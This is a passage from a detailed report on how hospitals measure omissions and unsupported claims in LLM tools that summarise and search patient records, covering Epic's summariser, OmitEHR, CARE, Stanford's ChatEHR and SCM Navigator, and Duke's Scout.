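| Formatting | 23 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Hallucinated or wrong statement | 5 |
| Too long, slow, repetitive or biased | 12 |

One summary omitted that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had summarised. Another left out premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual syndrome, even though the patient's medication had changed because of it. The physician who noticed this wondered whether the model was biased against considering women's symptoms.

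These counts cover only the problems that physicians noticed and chose to write down, and nobody compared every summary with the full chart, so they are not error rates. Omissions are harder to spot than wrong statements, so the true gap may be wider than 46 to 5. The positive and negative ratings were even less informative, because some positively rated summaries had comments describing problems, which a hospital that collected only ratings would have missed.

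One of the five comments about wrong statements concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The physician wrote that "severe" in the cardiology note had become "moderate" in the summary. In their discussion, Kahl and colleagues describe the reverse, with "moderate" becoming "severe". This report follows the physician's comment because it is more direct evidence. The error in that version is also more dangerous. Doctors usually recommend a new valve for severe stenosis with symptoms but mostly monitor moderate stenosis, so a summary that understated the severity could delay treatment.

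### A short limit and a single prompt

Kahl and colleagues point to two likely causes of the omissions. The first is the tool's limit of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words, which had to cover both the notes and the summary. One physician complained that only two notes fitted.

The second cause is that every site and specialty used the same fixed prompt. An emergency physician may need to know about a blood thinner and a recent operation, while a family doctor may want to know whether a cancer screening is overdue. Kahl and colleagues suggest writing separate prompts for different departments and purposes.

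A larger context window would help only with the first cause. It would not have helped the patient awaiting a transplant assessment, because the model had already received the relevant note.

Epic has since changed the product, but it can still read only roughly as much text as in 2024. Syfrah (2026) reproduces the registration of a randomised trial at UCLA, begun in February 2026, in which 284 outpatient clinicians either received Epic's summariser or worked as usual. The registration gives a limit of 24,000 characters or 30 notes and attributes it to the record software. At about four characters per token, 24,000 characters is around 6,000 tokens. Language models could accept far more by then. Kahl and colleagues cite GPT-5.1, which accepts 400,000 tokens, but warn that longer inputs cost more, take longer and can confuse a model.

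At UCLA, the software selects recent notes automatically, or the clinician can choose them. The trial's main outcome is how demanding visit preparation feels to clinicians, which does not show what the summaries leave out.

Other hospitals describe the current tools a little differently, perhaps because their versions or settings differ. *From Notes to Knowledge*, a set of training slides from Akron Children's, describes an outpatient summary covering the past three years. A staff notice from HMH Maestro (2026) says the software prepares the summary 36 hours before the appointment and includes notes from other organisations. The notice also lists separate summaries for hospital inpatients, so Epic no longer has one format for every setting. But the three-year window still excludes older events, and a summary prepared 36 hours ahead could miss a result filed the evening before the appointment.

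The summaries also link to the notes they draw on, according to Epic's *AI for Clinicians*. Akron Children's tells its staff to review the content for accuracy. The links help with that review but don't help staff find omissions.

### How often summaries leave things out

A model can omit a great deal even from a short note. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, by Williams, Bains and colleagues, examined GPT-4's summaries of a single clinician's note from each of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. The notes averaged about 800 words, and the researchers excluded any that might not fit in the context window. Physicians found omissions in 47 per cent of the summaries. The model most often left out findings from the physical examination, such as a heart murmur or a cut. One summary did not mention a concern about a Tylenol (paracetamol)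 overdose.

Hallucinations were nearly as common as omissions, appearing in 42 per cent of summaries, but many resulted from the study's design. The researchers had removed identifying details from the notes, and the model sometimes filled in the blanks. It also added standard follow-up advice that was not in the original note. The study's design does not explain the omissions, but what belongs in a summary is partly a matter of preference, and the reviewers disagreed about omissions slightly more often than about other errors.

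A much lower figure comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had a model write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, and doctors checked the notes sentence by sentence. The notes omitted 3.45 per cent of the transcript sentences, and 1.47 per cent of the sentences in the notes were hallucinated. These rates can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of 49,590 transcript sentences and the second is a share of 12,999 note sentences. Per note, there were about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations. About one omission in six was major, meaning it could change the diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

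In these tests, a revised prompt that asked for more detail and for important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, cut major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes. Another variant, which had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, produced 47 major omissions. These results support the view that Epic's single prompt contributed to the omissions in San Diego, and they show why a hospital should test a new prompt before using it.

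Omissions are also the most common error in ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five products on 14 simulated visits at Oregon Health & Science University. On average, the notes omitted or misreported 26.3 per cent of the key facts, and about three-quarters of these errors were omissions. Two products left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) also found that omissions were the main type of error in seven scribes.

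| Study | Material summarised | Omissions | Wrong or unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | Notes from patients' charts | 46 comments on 147 summaries | 5 comments |
| Williams and colleagues | One emergency note | 47% of summaries | Hallucinations in 42%, inaccuracies in 10% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Consultation transcript | About 3.8 per note | About 0.4 hallucinations per note |
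| Anderson and colleagues | Recorded consultation | About 20% of key facts | About 3% of key facts, plus 3% partly correct |

The studies count different things, so their rates cannot be ranked or averaged. A scribe, for example, turns speech into a note, while a chart summariser chooses among years of documents. In all four studies, though, omissions outnumbered wrong statements, narrowly in San Francisco and by a wide margin elsewhere.

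Anderson and colleagues also found that the products tended to miss different facts. All five correctly reported the same 36 per cent or so of the key facts, and there were only 4 per cent that none reported correctly. Comparing two independently written summaries might therefore expose many omissions, though someone would have to resolve the differences.

### Clinicians leave things out too

Asgari and colleagues cite earlier estimates that human-written clinical notes contain about four omissions on average, close to their own figure for the model.

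For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven British primary care doctors wrote 70 simulated patient records, each with ten consultations. GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record each summarised it in about 100 words. Three other doctors then rated the two summaries without being told who had written them.

GPT-4 was better than the doctors at avoiding important omissions. The doctors' summaries still scored slightly higher overall, 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00, probably mainly because GPT-4 included too much unimportant material. Raters found nothing superfluous in 92 per cent of the doctors' summaries but only 41 per cent of GPT-4's. Errors were similarly rare in both, with 11 incidents in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'.

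The blinding was weak, because the raters correctly identified the author about 90 per cent of the time. They were also co-authors of the study, so their expectations may have influenced the scores. The time difference is more certain. The doctors took a median of seven minutes to read a record, while GPT-4 summarised it in 16 seconds.

*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) found that "one-liners" by a newer model, GPT-4o, were rated more complete than physicians'. A one-liner is the sentence an emergency physician uses to introduce a patient's history and current problem. Emergency physicians compared GPT-4o's sentence with the original physician's for 99 real visits. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o scored 3.69 for completeness and 4.18 for accuracy, against 3.25 and 3.40 for the physicians. Reviewers preferred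 GPT-4o's version in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties.

This comparison favoured the model in one respect. The reviewers judged both sentences against the notes supplied to GPT-4o, so a true detail that the original physician had learned at the bedside could look unsupported. Only one reviewer rated each case, and the preference for GPT-4o was small enough to be due to chance.

Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that even older models can match busy clinicians at summarising a short record or a small set of notes. Neither tested a chart with hundreds of documents. Ratings of the text also do not capture what a doctor learns from reading the record to write a summary. A doctor who leaves something out has usually read about it and may remember it later, while a doctor who reads only the model's summary never knew about it.

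### Learning from old summaries what matters

Software that detects omissions automatically has to decide which facts in the record were important and then check whether the summary contains them. A language model can do the check fairly easily, but deciding which facts were important is harder, and asking a model to judge every sentence in a long record is expensive.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to the first task. They treated what doctors had included in past hospital summaries as evidence of what those doctors considered important. The Stanford team used 5,000 admissions to internal medicine at a large academic hospital, with 2.9 million sentences of notes. Each admission also had a doctor's "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay, written before language models were widely used.

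GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared each sentence in the notes with the doctor's summary and gave it one of three labels:

- 0 if the summary did not reflect the sentence
- 1 if the summary reflected it indirectly, for example by naming a treatment without the dose
- 2 if the summary stated the same fact

About 64 per cent of sentences received a 0, 31 per cent a 1 and 6 per cent a 2. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict, from the notes alone, the probability that a sentence would receive a 1 or a 2, which they call the sentence's salience. The model uses the words of the sentence, its position, the type of note, how often the sentence recurs and the other sentences from the admission.

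When a language model drafts a new summary, OmitEHR scores every sentence in the notes and keeps the K most salient. Lin and colleagues set K to 100. A language model then checks only those 100 against the draft, using the same three labels. OmitEHR flags a sentence if it is in the top K and has a coverage label of 0:

O(B) = TopK(S; f_sal) ∩ {s ∈ S : f_cov(s, B) = 0}

Here S is the set of sentences in the notes, B is the draft summary, f_sal gives a sentence's salience, and f_cov gives its coverage label. The symbol ∩ means a sentence must belong to both sets.

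Suppose the notes contain five sentences, K is 3, and a draft reads, "Admitted with blood clots in the lungs and treated with apixaban."

| Sentence in the notes | Salience | Coverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT shows clots in both lungs | 0.95 | 2 | Not flagged |
| Started apixaban 10 mg twice daily | 0.91 | 1 | Not flagged |
| Stopped aspirin because of a stomach bleed | 0.84 | 0 | Flagged |
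| 8 mm lung nodule, repeat CT in six months | 0.38 | Not checked | Not flagged |
| All other systems reviewed and negative | 0.03 | Not checked | Not flagged |

OmitEHR correctly flags the bleed, which matters a great deal for a patient starting an anticoagulant. It does not flag the missing apixaban dose, because the draft mentions the drug and so the sentence gets a 1. In the 25 admissions clinicians later reviewed, a quarter of the 2,500 sentences checked received a 1, so OmitEHR would not have flagged any detail missing from them.

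### What the clinicians confirmed

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, wrote the summaries for those 25 admissions. The researchers compared OmitEHR with a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini scored the importance of every sentence. Two board-certified clinicians independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each system without knowing which system had produced them.

| Result | OmitEHR | Full language-model pipeline |
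|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Candidates confirmed by at least one clinician | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Admissions with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The summaries therefore had real gaps, and OmitEHR found more of them in a list of the same length. But both clinicians rejected 109 of its 250 candidates, mostly because they thought the information was not important enough. Each candidate came with a short explanation written by a language model, which may have made some omissions look more important than they were. Both systems' candidates had these explanations, so the absolute numbers are more doubtful than the comparison between the systems.

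The review measured how many of the flagged sentences were true omissions, but not how many omissions OmitEHR missed. To find that out, the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. In the larger test set, the top 100 sentences contained on average only 52 per cent of those labelled salient, which suggests that OmitEHR misses many omissions. The top 400 contained 92 per cent, but checking that many sentences costs more and gives clinicians more to read.

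It is also uncertain whether the trained model judges importance better than a language model does. The trained model ranked sentences slightly better in the main test, but that test used labels from GPT-5-mini, which was also the source of its training data. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, the language model did at least as well, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

OmitEHR took 17.7 to 19.5 seconds per summary and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on the model that checked coverage. The full pipeline cost about six times as much, and its cost rises with the length of the record, whereas OmitEHR uses only 100 language-model checks however long the record is. Labelling all 5,000 admissions added a one-time cost of $678. At the lowest price per summary, checking the 16 million summaries a month that Epic reports would cost about $480,000 a month.

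OmitEHR, too, can find only what is in the notes it receives. In the Stanford test, it read every note from the admission except the discharge summary. Scoring salience costs about $0.002 per admission, so the detector can read much more of the chart than the summariser does.

### Inherited blind spots

A model that learns importance from past summaries also learns to discount what doctors habitually left out of them. In the invented example, if doctors treating blood clots seldom mentioned incidental lung nodules, the model would give such findings low salience. A language model drafting the summary might also leave out the nodule, and the detector would not flag the omission. The patient could then miss the follow-up scan.

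The same problem could affect groups of patients. The San Diego physician suspected that the summariser overlooked women's symptoms. If doctors' summaries had also neglected those symptoms, a detector trained on them would probably miss the omission. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may not capture everything important, but their review could not measure the effect because the clinicians judged only sentences that one of the systems had ranked highly.

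Which facts are important also depends on who is reading the summary and what they need to know. OmitEHR gives each sentence the same score for every reader, much as Epic's early tool used one prompt for every specialty. The researchers propose adapting the score to the clinician's specialty and question. They would also need to test it in other specialties and hospitals, since all the data came from internal medicine at one hospital.

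### CARE and the price of a guarantee

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use language models to judge both importance and coverage, and add a statistical limit on how much the system may miss. GPT-5-mini scores each source sentence five times, and the software averages the scores. It then flags a sentence for review if two conditions hold:

importance ≥ τ and non-coverage ≥ γ

The thresholds τ and γ determine how much a clinician has to read. To set them, the researchers used documents in which GPT-5, a more capable model, had already labelled the omissions. For each document they calculated the share of omissions that a pair of thresholds would miss:

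loss = omissions not flagged / all omissions

The calibration begins with both thresholds at zero, which flags the whole source and misses nothing. It tests stricter and stricter pairs until it can no longer show with enough confidence that the average loss is at most 15 per cent. It then uses the passing pair that flags the fewest sentences. The procedure gives 95 per cent confidence that the average loss on similar documents will stay within the limit. It needs at least 19 labelled documents, because 0.85¹⁹ is about 0.046, just under the permitted 5 per cent chance of error.

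The two thresholds have to be set together. When the researchers calibrated the importance threshold alone and then added a coverage threshold, the average loss rose to between 19 and 50 per cent, because the coverage threshold removed real omissions that the importance threshold would have flagged.

With joint calibration, CARE stayed within its limit on all five collections of documents, missing an average of 2 to 10 per cent of omissions. It flagged 26 to 29 per cent of the source sentences in short documents and 62 to 72 per cent in long ones. For one hospital's discharge summaries, it flagged about 236 of 358 sentences, which would save a clinician little reading.

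Part of the problem is how the labels define an omission. In that collection, GPT-5 had marked 61 per cent of the source sentences as important omissions, far more than could fit in summaries about a tenth as long as the source. The labelling also relied on a human-written summary as a guide to what was important, so CARE may miss some of the same omissions as OmitEHR.

The guarantee applies to GPT-5's labels and may not hold for a particular clinician's. In a small check on consultation notes, CARE missed 6.7 per cent of the omissions that one clinician identified and 21 per cent of those that another identified. The guarantee is also an average across documents, and 56 to 94 per cent of the long documents, depending on the collection, still had at least one omission that CARE did not flag.

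Lin and colleagues did not test OmitEHR against CARE itself. Their comparison pipeline scored importance with a language model, as CARE does, but had no calibrated thresholds. The two tools also suit different purposes. In the clinician review, OmitEHR listed ten candidates with no guarantee about the rest, while CARE limits the average share it misses but may need a very long list to do so. CARE cost an estimated $0.87 per document for the longest records.

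Bedi and colleagues also tested whether flags help clinicians. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews in which they looked for important information missing from a summary and then edited the summary. Without CARE, they found 50.4 per cent of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled, even though they were looking for omissions and had the source in front of them. A clinician reading a summary between appointments would probably find fewer.

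With CARE, the share of omissions found rose to 79.0 per cent, and the reviews took no longer, at about 11 minutes each. But the 79.0 per cent includes omissions that CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician agreed. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3 per cent of omissions, an improvement that could be due to chance, and only about half of the sentences that CARE had flagged. In an automated check of the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without CARE, so there is no clear evidence yet that the flags improved the summary the next clinician would read.

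## Stanford's ChatEHR: counting errors in an open-ended tool

Clinicians can ask Stanford's ChatEHR anything about a chart, so nobody can write out the correct answers in advance, which makes its errors hard to count. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) estimates these errors from real conversations.

Stanford's staff had been able to use a secure chatbot since January 2024, but they had to copy text from the chart into it. ChatEHR loads the record automatically. Fifteen people began testing it in January 2025, and about 150 had joined by June. On 9 September the hospitals opened it to all their physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners.

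### Choices before the first question

A clinician who opens ChatEHR first sees a menu of time ranges and data types, including notes, medication orders, laboratory results and records from other hospitals. The software then loads everything that matches the selection into the model's context window.

The choices of time range and data type limit what the answer can contain. Suppose an oncologist selects Stanford's notes from the past year and asks, "What chemotherapy has he had?" The patient had one course this spring and another in 2021 at a different hospital. ChatEHR correctly describes the spring course but omits the earlier one, which falls outside both selections. If both courses included doxorubicin, the omission could be dangerous, because that drug damages the heart and has a lifetime dose limit.

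If the model can't find an answer, ChatEHR's standing instructions require it to explain that the information may be missing from the data or fall outside the selected period. In this example the model has found some chemotherapy, so the instruction doesn't apply. The chat window also displays the selected options, which helps the oncologist but not a colleague who later reads the answer in a note.

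About two-thirds of sessions did not use every available type of data. That will often be sensible, such as when a doctor only wants yesterday's blood results.

Some records run to 20 million tokens, far too many for a single context window, so the software splits them into chunks, sends the chunks to several model calls at once and combines the results. According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), the calls handle separate kinds of data, such as medications, laboratory results and procedures. This avoids cutting off the oldest notes, but it could hide connections between different kinds of data. One call might process a new prescription while another processes results showing that the patient's kidneys are failing, and neither would have enough information to flag that the dose is now too high. The final answer may not show that the record was split.

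### Checking a summary claim by claim

The usual way to check a long text automatically is to break it into short statements and look each one up. FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues published in 2023, gives the result as a fraction:

score = claims that the source supports / all claims in the text

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to patient records. A language model splits the summary into claims and the patient's notes into facts. For each claim, the software retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best-performing version. An LLM judge (a language model used to grade another model's output) then labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

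In one example, VeriFact split a summary about a 77-year-old man with infected bile ducts into 30 claims and found support for 27, a score of 0.9. One of the other three claims was that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, with three clinicians per statement. VeriFact matched the clinicians' final verdict on 88.8 per cent of single claims from model-written summaries, about as often as the clinicians agreed with one another (88.5 per cent).

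Most of those claims were plainly supported, though, and easy to agree on. Agreement fell to 34 per cent on claims that at least one clinician had marked "not supported". Selecting claims with a negative vote inevitably lowers agreement somewhat, but agreement corrected for chance was also close to zero. An error count depends on these claims, so even a careful human count would vary a lot depending on who did it.

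Stanford's checker for ChatEHR is a simplified version of VeriFact. It splits each summary into overlapping 500-character pieces instead of single claims, and retrieves up to 200 similar pieces of the record for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then decides whether the record supports every relevant fact in the piece and explains its decision in one or two sentences. A second prompt sorts the errors described in those explanations into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

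This design could overcount or undercount errors. Two hundred pieces hold at most 100,000 characters, or about 25,000 tokens, so a true statement whose source lies elsewhere in a long record may count as a hallucination. A short explanation may also mention only some of the mistakes in a piece, leaving the rest uncounted. The separate counts of hallucinations and inaccuracies are probably less reliable than the total, because VeriFact often confused its two negative labels.

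### 16,500 unsupported claims in twelve weeks

Shah and colleagues ran the checker on summaries from July 2025, before the wider launch, and on a 10 per cent sample of conversations from the twelve weeks after it.

| | July 2025 | 9 September to 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
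| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with one unsupported claim or none | 44% | 50% |

The slight improvement may mean little, since the users and their questions had changed. The errors were spread unevenly across summaries. If half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, the other half must have averaged at least 3.7 for the overall mean to be 2.33.

Besides the mistakes over order, numbers and people that Trang reported, a manual review of the July summaries found that the model sometimes inferred the wrong overall plan, such as by describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. A wrong plan is probably the hardest of these mistakes to catch, because a reader may need to read several notes to work out what the doctors were investigating. ChatEHR did not yet link each fact to its source, so even checking a number took some searching.

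ChatEHR produced 23,633 answers in those twelve weeks, and about 30 per cent of them, roughly 7,100, were summaries. At 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, they would contain about 16,500 such claims, or nearly 200 a day. About 100 people used the tool on a typical day, so each would receive about two unsupported claims a day on average.

Many of these claims will have been harmless. Naming the wrong author of a note rarely changes a patient's treatment, whereas a wrong potassium value might. The checker's second prompt also instructs it to rate the worst harm each summary could cause, from no harm to death, but Shah and colleagues do not report the ratings. If one claim in a hundred could affect care, there would have been about 165 such claims in twelve weeks. That proportion is invented, and the true one could be much higher or lower.

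The average also doesn't account for how many claims each summary contains. Two or three unsupported claims would be a poor result in a summary of 20 claims but a fairly good one in a summary of 200. A FActScore would show the difference, but Shah and colleagues report only the number of errors.

### Omissions and later tests

The checker starts from the summary, so it cannot detect omissions. An empty summary would get a perfect result, and a model could lower its error count by writing less. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in VeriFact. OmitEHR, also from Stanford, addresses it by starting from the notes. VeriFact also treats whatever is in the record as true, so it would not flag an old misdiagnosis repeated in a summary.

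A later Stanford study suggests that omissions are now the larger problem. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, tested nine models on 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients, most of whom had hundreds of notes. They did not test ChatEHR itself, and some of the models were released after it launched. In a sample of answers to 50 questions, the record supported 99.2 per cent of the facts stated. But the best system, which used Claude Opus 4.7, included only 78 per cent of the facts in the reference answers.

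In one case, the question was about previous pancreatitis in a patient who had arrived with upper abdominal pain. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed two episodes linked to alcohol, in December 2020 and May 2022. It left out two admissions later in 2022, when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. A doctor who saw only the confirmed episodes might be too quick to diagnose another.

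When the software supplied only the latest 180,000 tokens of notes, the share of facts that models recovered was 25 percentage points lower for questions that needed older evidence. ChatEHR splits long records instead of truncating them, which should avoid this failure, but a clinician who selects a short time range also excludes older notes.

Some of the apparent omissions came from different interpretations of the question. Cahoon and colleagues generated more specific versions of 100 of their questions, for example by stating a period or clinical focus. Physicians accepted at least one alternative reading for 87 of them. Scoring each answer against the reading it fitted best raised the share of facts recovered by 12 points on average. Some omissions remained, but a test with a single correct answer can penalise a model for interpreting a question in a reasonable way that the test didn't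 specify.

### Monitoring questions that nobody planned

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, can cover only the uses its designers thought of. Shah and colleagues used language models and clustering software to sort ChatEHR's logged questions and found 849 kinds of task. Requests for summaries made up 30.3 per cent of the questions, and requests to look something up, such as "any recent chemotherapy for this patient?", made up another 27.6 per cent.

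Stanford researchers had compiled a catalogue of 121 medical tasks for testing language models. Only ten of the 20 most common tasks in ChatEHR matched an entry, so tests built from the catalogue would have missed the other ten. However, the sorting of questions into tasks was rough, and clinicians who checked 100 questions agreed with the assigned task 73.5 per cent of the time. Prepared questions also tend to be clearer than real ones, as Lee and colleagues found when they counted requests for clarification.

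Stanford therefore monitors the tool in use. It tracks technical failures and response times, samples summaries for the checker, and lets users rate each answer with a thumbs up or down. About 5 per cent of users leave ratings, and two-thirds of those ratings are positive.

With so few volunteers, the ratings can't provide an error rate, but they can show where to look first. Users approved of 95.6 per cent of rated answers about barriers to a patient's discharge, compared with 72.6 per cent of those summarising a patient's history. They also approved of answers about a patient's history more often when they had asked a question (77.3 per cent) than when they had given an instruction to summarise (67.3 per cent). The reason for this gap isn't clear from the ratings, though users who give a thumbs down can describe the error in a text box.

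Users may also stop rating answers. At the Brussels hospital, Griot and colleagues received less feedback after the pilot ended and the chatbot became routine. Checking a sample of logged answers, as they suggest, avoids this problem, but Stanford ran its checker only on summaries. The figure of 16,500 leaves out the other 70 per cent of answers, including short replies to questions such as "Is she on a blood thinner?"

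### A fixed task: which surgical patients need a second doctor

Stanford also uses ChatEHR's underlying software for what it calls automations, each of which applies a fixed prompt to the same types of data every time. It had seven in routine use when Shah and colleagues wrote. Because an automation's task doesn't change, clinicians can prepare a reference set of cases with correct answers, and the team can retest the automation on that set whenever the model changes.

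*Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools, SCM Navigator. In surgical co-management (SCM), a hospital physician helps surgeons care for patients with complicated medical conditions. The day before surgery, the tool reads each patient's anaesthesia note and medication list and looks for criteria such as heart failure, diabetes or a previous stroke. It answers "affirmative", "maybe" or "negative", with a reason, and a physician makes the decision.

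Two physicians and a medical student built the reference set by agreeing on the correct answer for 232 past operations. OpenAI's o3-mini was right in 96 per cent of cases and found 91 per cent of eligible patients, whereas physicians had found only 55 per cent during routine care. GPT-4o mini found 23 per cent, so the team could reject it before it affected anyone. These scores may be slightly too high, because the team also used these cases to develop the tool.

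From September 2025 to February 2026, SCM Navigator assessed 6,193 operations and flagged 1,582. Physicians recorded their own decisions for 1,077 cases. In those cases, the tool flagged 94 per cent of the patients whom physicians considered suitable (its sensitivity) and left unflagged 74 per cent of those they considered unsuitable (its specificity).

The reported sensitivity is probably too high. Physicians gave feedback on 31 per cent of flagged cases but only 13 per cent of unflagged ones, and any missed patients would be among the unflagged cases. If the reviewed cases were typical of their groups, sensitivity across all 6,193 operations would be about 86 per cent, and specificity would rise to about 87 per cent.

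Wang and colleagues examined all 19 cases in which the tool answered "negative" and the physician disagreed:

| Reason for the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The criteria left out a relevant condition, such as active substance use | 7 |
| The physician overlooked that an outside medical group was managing the patient | 3 |
| The physician probably clicked "yes" by mistake | 3 |
| A complication arose after the assessment | 2 |
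| The anaesthesia note was missing or incomplete | 2 |
| The model missed a criterion that was clearly in the note | 2 |

Only two of the 19 were errors by the model. The most common cause was a list of criteria that people had written, which is easy to correct because everyone can read it. ChatEHR's chat window has no equivalent list for most questions.

The physicians' decisions were an imperfect standard as well. Physicians saw the tool's recommendation before recording their own, which may have increased their agreement with it. They also rejected some correct flags. The researchers reviewed 15 patients whom physicians had declined as not complex enough and had not seen later, and found that six clearly met the criteria.

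### The diagnosis in the outside records

ChatEHR can also find things that people have missed. In the unsolved biopsy case that opened STAT's August report, ChatEHR found a diagnosis of sarcomatoid squamous cell carcinoma, a rare form of a common cancer, in records from another hospital. Skin pathology specialists then looked at the case, and the patient received a definite diagnosis of that cancer. Outside records are one of the data types that ChatEHR users can leave out.

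This is one pilot user's account, and nobody has counted how often the tool makes such finds. Shah and colleagues estimate that the tool saves 50 hours a day, assuming that 100 daily users each ask three questions and save ten minutes per question. At $120 an hour, that time is worth about $2.2 million a year, compared with roughly $20,000 in model costs plus staff time. The estimate does not subtract time spent checking answers.

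Users may check the tool's output less as they get used to it, so Shah and colleagues recommend tracking how often users open the source documents. This would give hospitals some evidence of how many errors go unnoticed.

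## Duke's Scout: cited answers, two defects and staged approval

Duke University's health system in North Carolina built its record assistant, Scout, around the source links that ChatEHR lacked at launch. Every claim in an answer carries a citation, and clicking it opens a panel, called an evidence card, that shows the supporting passage or data point. The team that built Scout has published two studies of it. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues) compares it with searching the chart by hand. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers its first eleven months of use and describes two defects.

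Each Scout request covers one patient and one task. The clinician can narrow the search by date, visit or type of note, or add records from other hospitals, then types a prompt such as "is patient on immunotherapy?", an example from Duke's logs. Scout kept no memory of earlier requests during the study period, so, unlike in Lee's trial of database questions, a misunderstanding could not carry over from one question to the next. In a security review, testers tried to extract data across patients and failed.

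A main language model, the orchestrator, plans the search. It can hand parts of it to subagents, which are separate model calls that each handle one kind of data, such as notes or laboratory results. If a doctor asks whether a drug affected a patient's kidney tests, Scout can first find when doctors ordered the drug and then search for results from the relevant period. Each subagent returns the identifier of every item it used, and the software builds the evidence cards from these identifiers. Half of the answers took under 40 seconds, but one in ten took more than two and a half minutes.

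### What a citation can confirm

A citation lets the reader check that a statement has a source, but the source may support only part of the statement. Suppose Scout answers, "Cardiology stopped her apixaban on 3 March because of bleeding," and the card shows "apixaban stopped 3/3". The card confirms the drug and the date but not the reason, which may matter most to a doctor deciding whether to restart the drug.

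This kind of partial support is common. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with a word-for-word quotation after every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent. The best models reached 72 to 78 per cent. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, they found full support for 85.1 per cent of Claude Opus 5's claims, so most of the claims were sound, though many were poorly documented. These rates may not apply to Scout, which the study did not include, because guidelines are much tidier than patient notes.

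Scout's citations, like the source links in Epic's summaries, don't reveal omissions. They also can't show whether the model interpreted the question as the doctor meant it. If a doctor asked about past bleeding and the model counted only bleeding since the current drug was started, every link would still work. Citations help only if clinicians open the links, and a later section on discharge summaries examines whether they do.

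### The randomised trial

The trial ran from September to December 2025. Seven senior physicians from different specialties each wrote a realistic task and chose ten charts they knew well. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff then completed their specialty's task for all ten charts, which gave 200 cases. Each participant was randomly assigned to start with Scout or with the record alone, and switched after five charts. In this crossover design, each person serves as their own comparison.

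The typical time (the geometric mean) fell from 9.67 minutes with the record alone to 6.03 minutes with Scout, a reduction of 37.6 per cent. The time with Scout included waiting for the answer and checking it until the participant felt comfortable handing it over. Participants timed themselves and knew which tool they were using, but careless timing is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

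The physician who wrote each task graded the results from 0 to 10 without knowing who had used Scout. For quality, the trial tested whether Scout was noninferior, meaning no more than half a point worse. To show this, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference had to stay above −0.5.

| Quality score | Record alone | With Scout | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
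|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 7.39 | 8.23 | +0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Accuracy | 8.08 | 8.28 | +0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Relevance | 8.50 | 8.55 | +0.05 (−0.33 to 0.43) |

Scout passed on all three measures, and its results were clearly more complete. This is some of the best evidence so far that a record assistant can save time without lowering average quality. The evidence applies to clinicians working with Scout, because participants could correct its answers before submitting them.

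The gain in completeness probably depends on the type of task. Participants filled in templates that listed what to find, such as the date a patient started dialysis and the most recent heart scan, so missing items were easy to notice. Omissions are harder to notice in a patient summary, which has no such list, and summaries were the most common use of Scout in practice, at 40.4 per cent of tasks.

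An average can also hide rare, serious errors. If the accuracy score for one result in fifty dropped from 8 to 0, the mean would fall by only 0.16 points, well within the margin.

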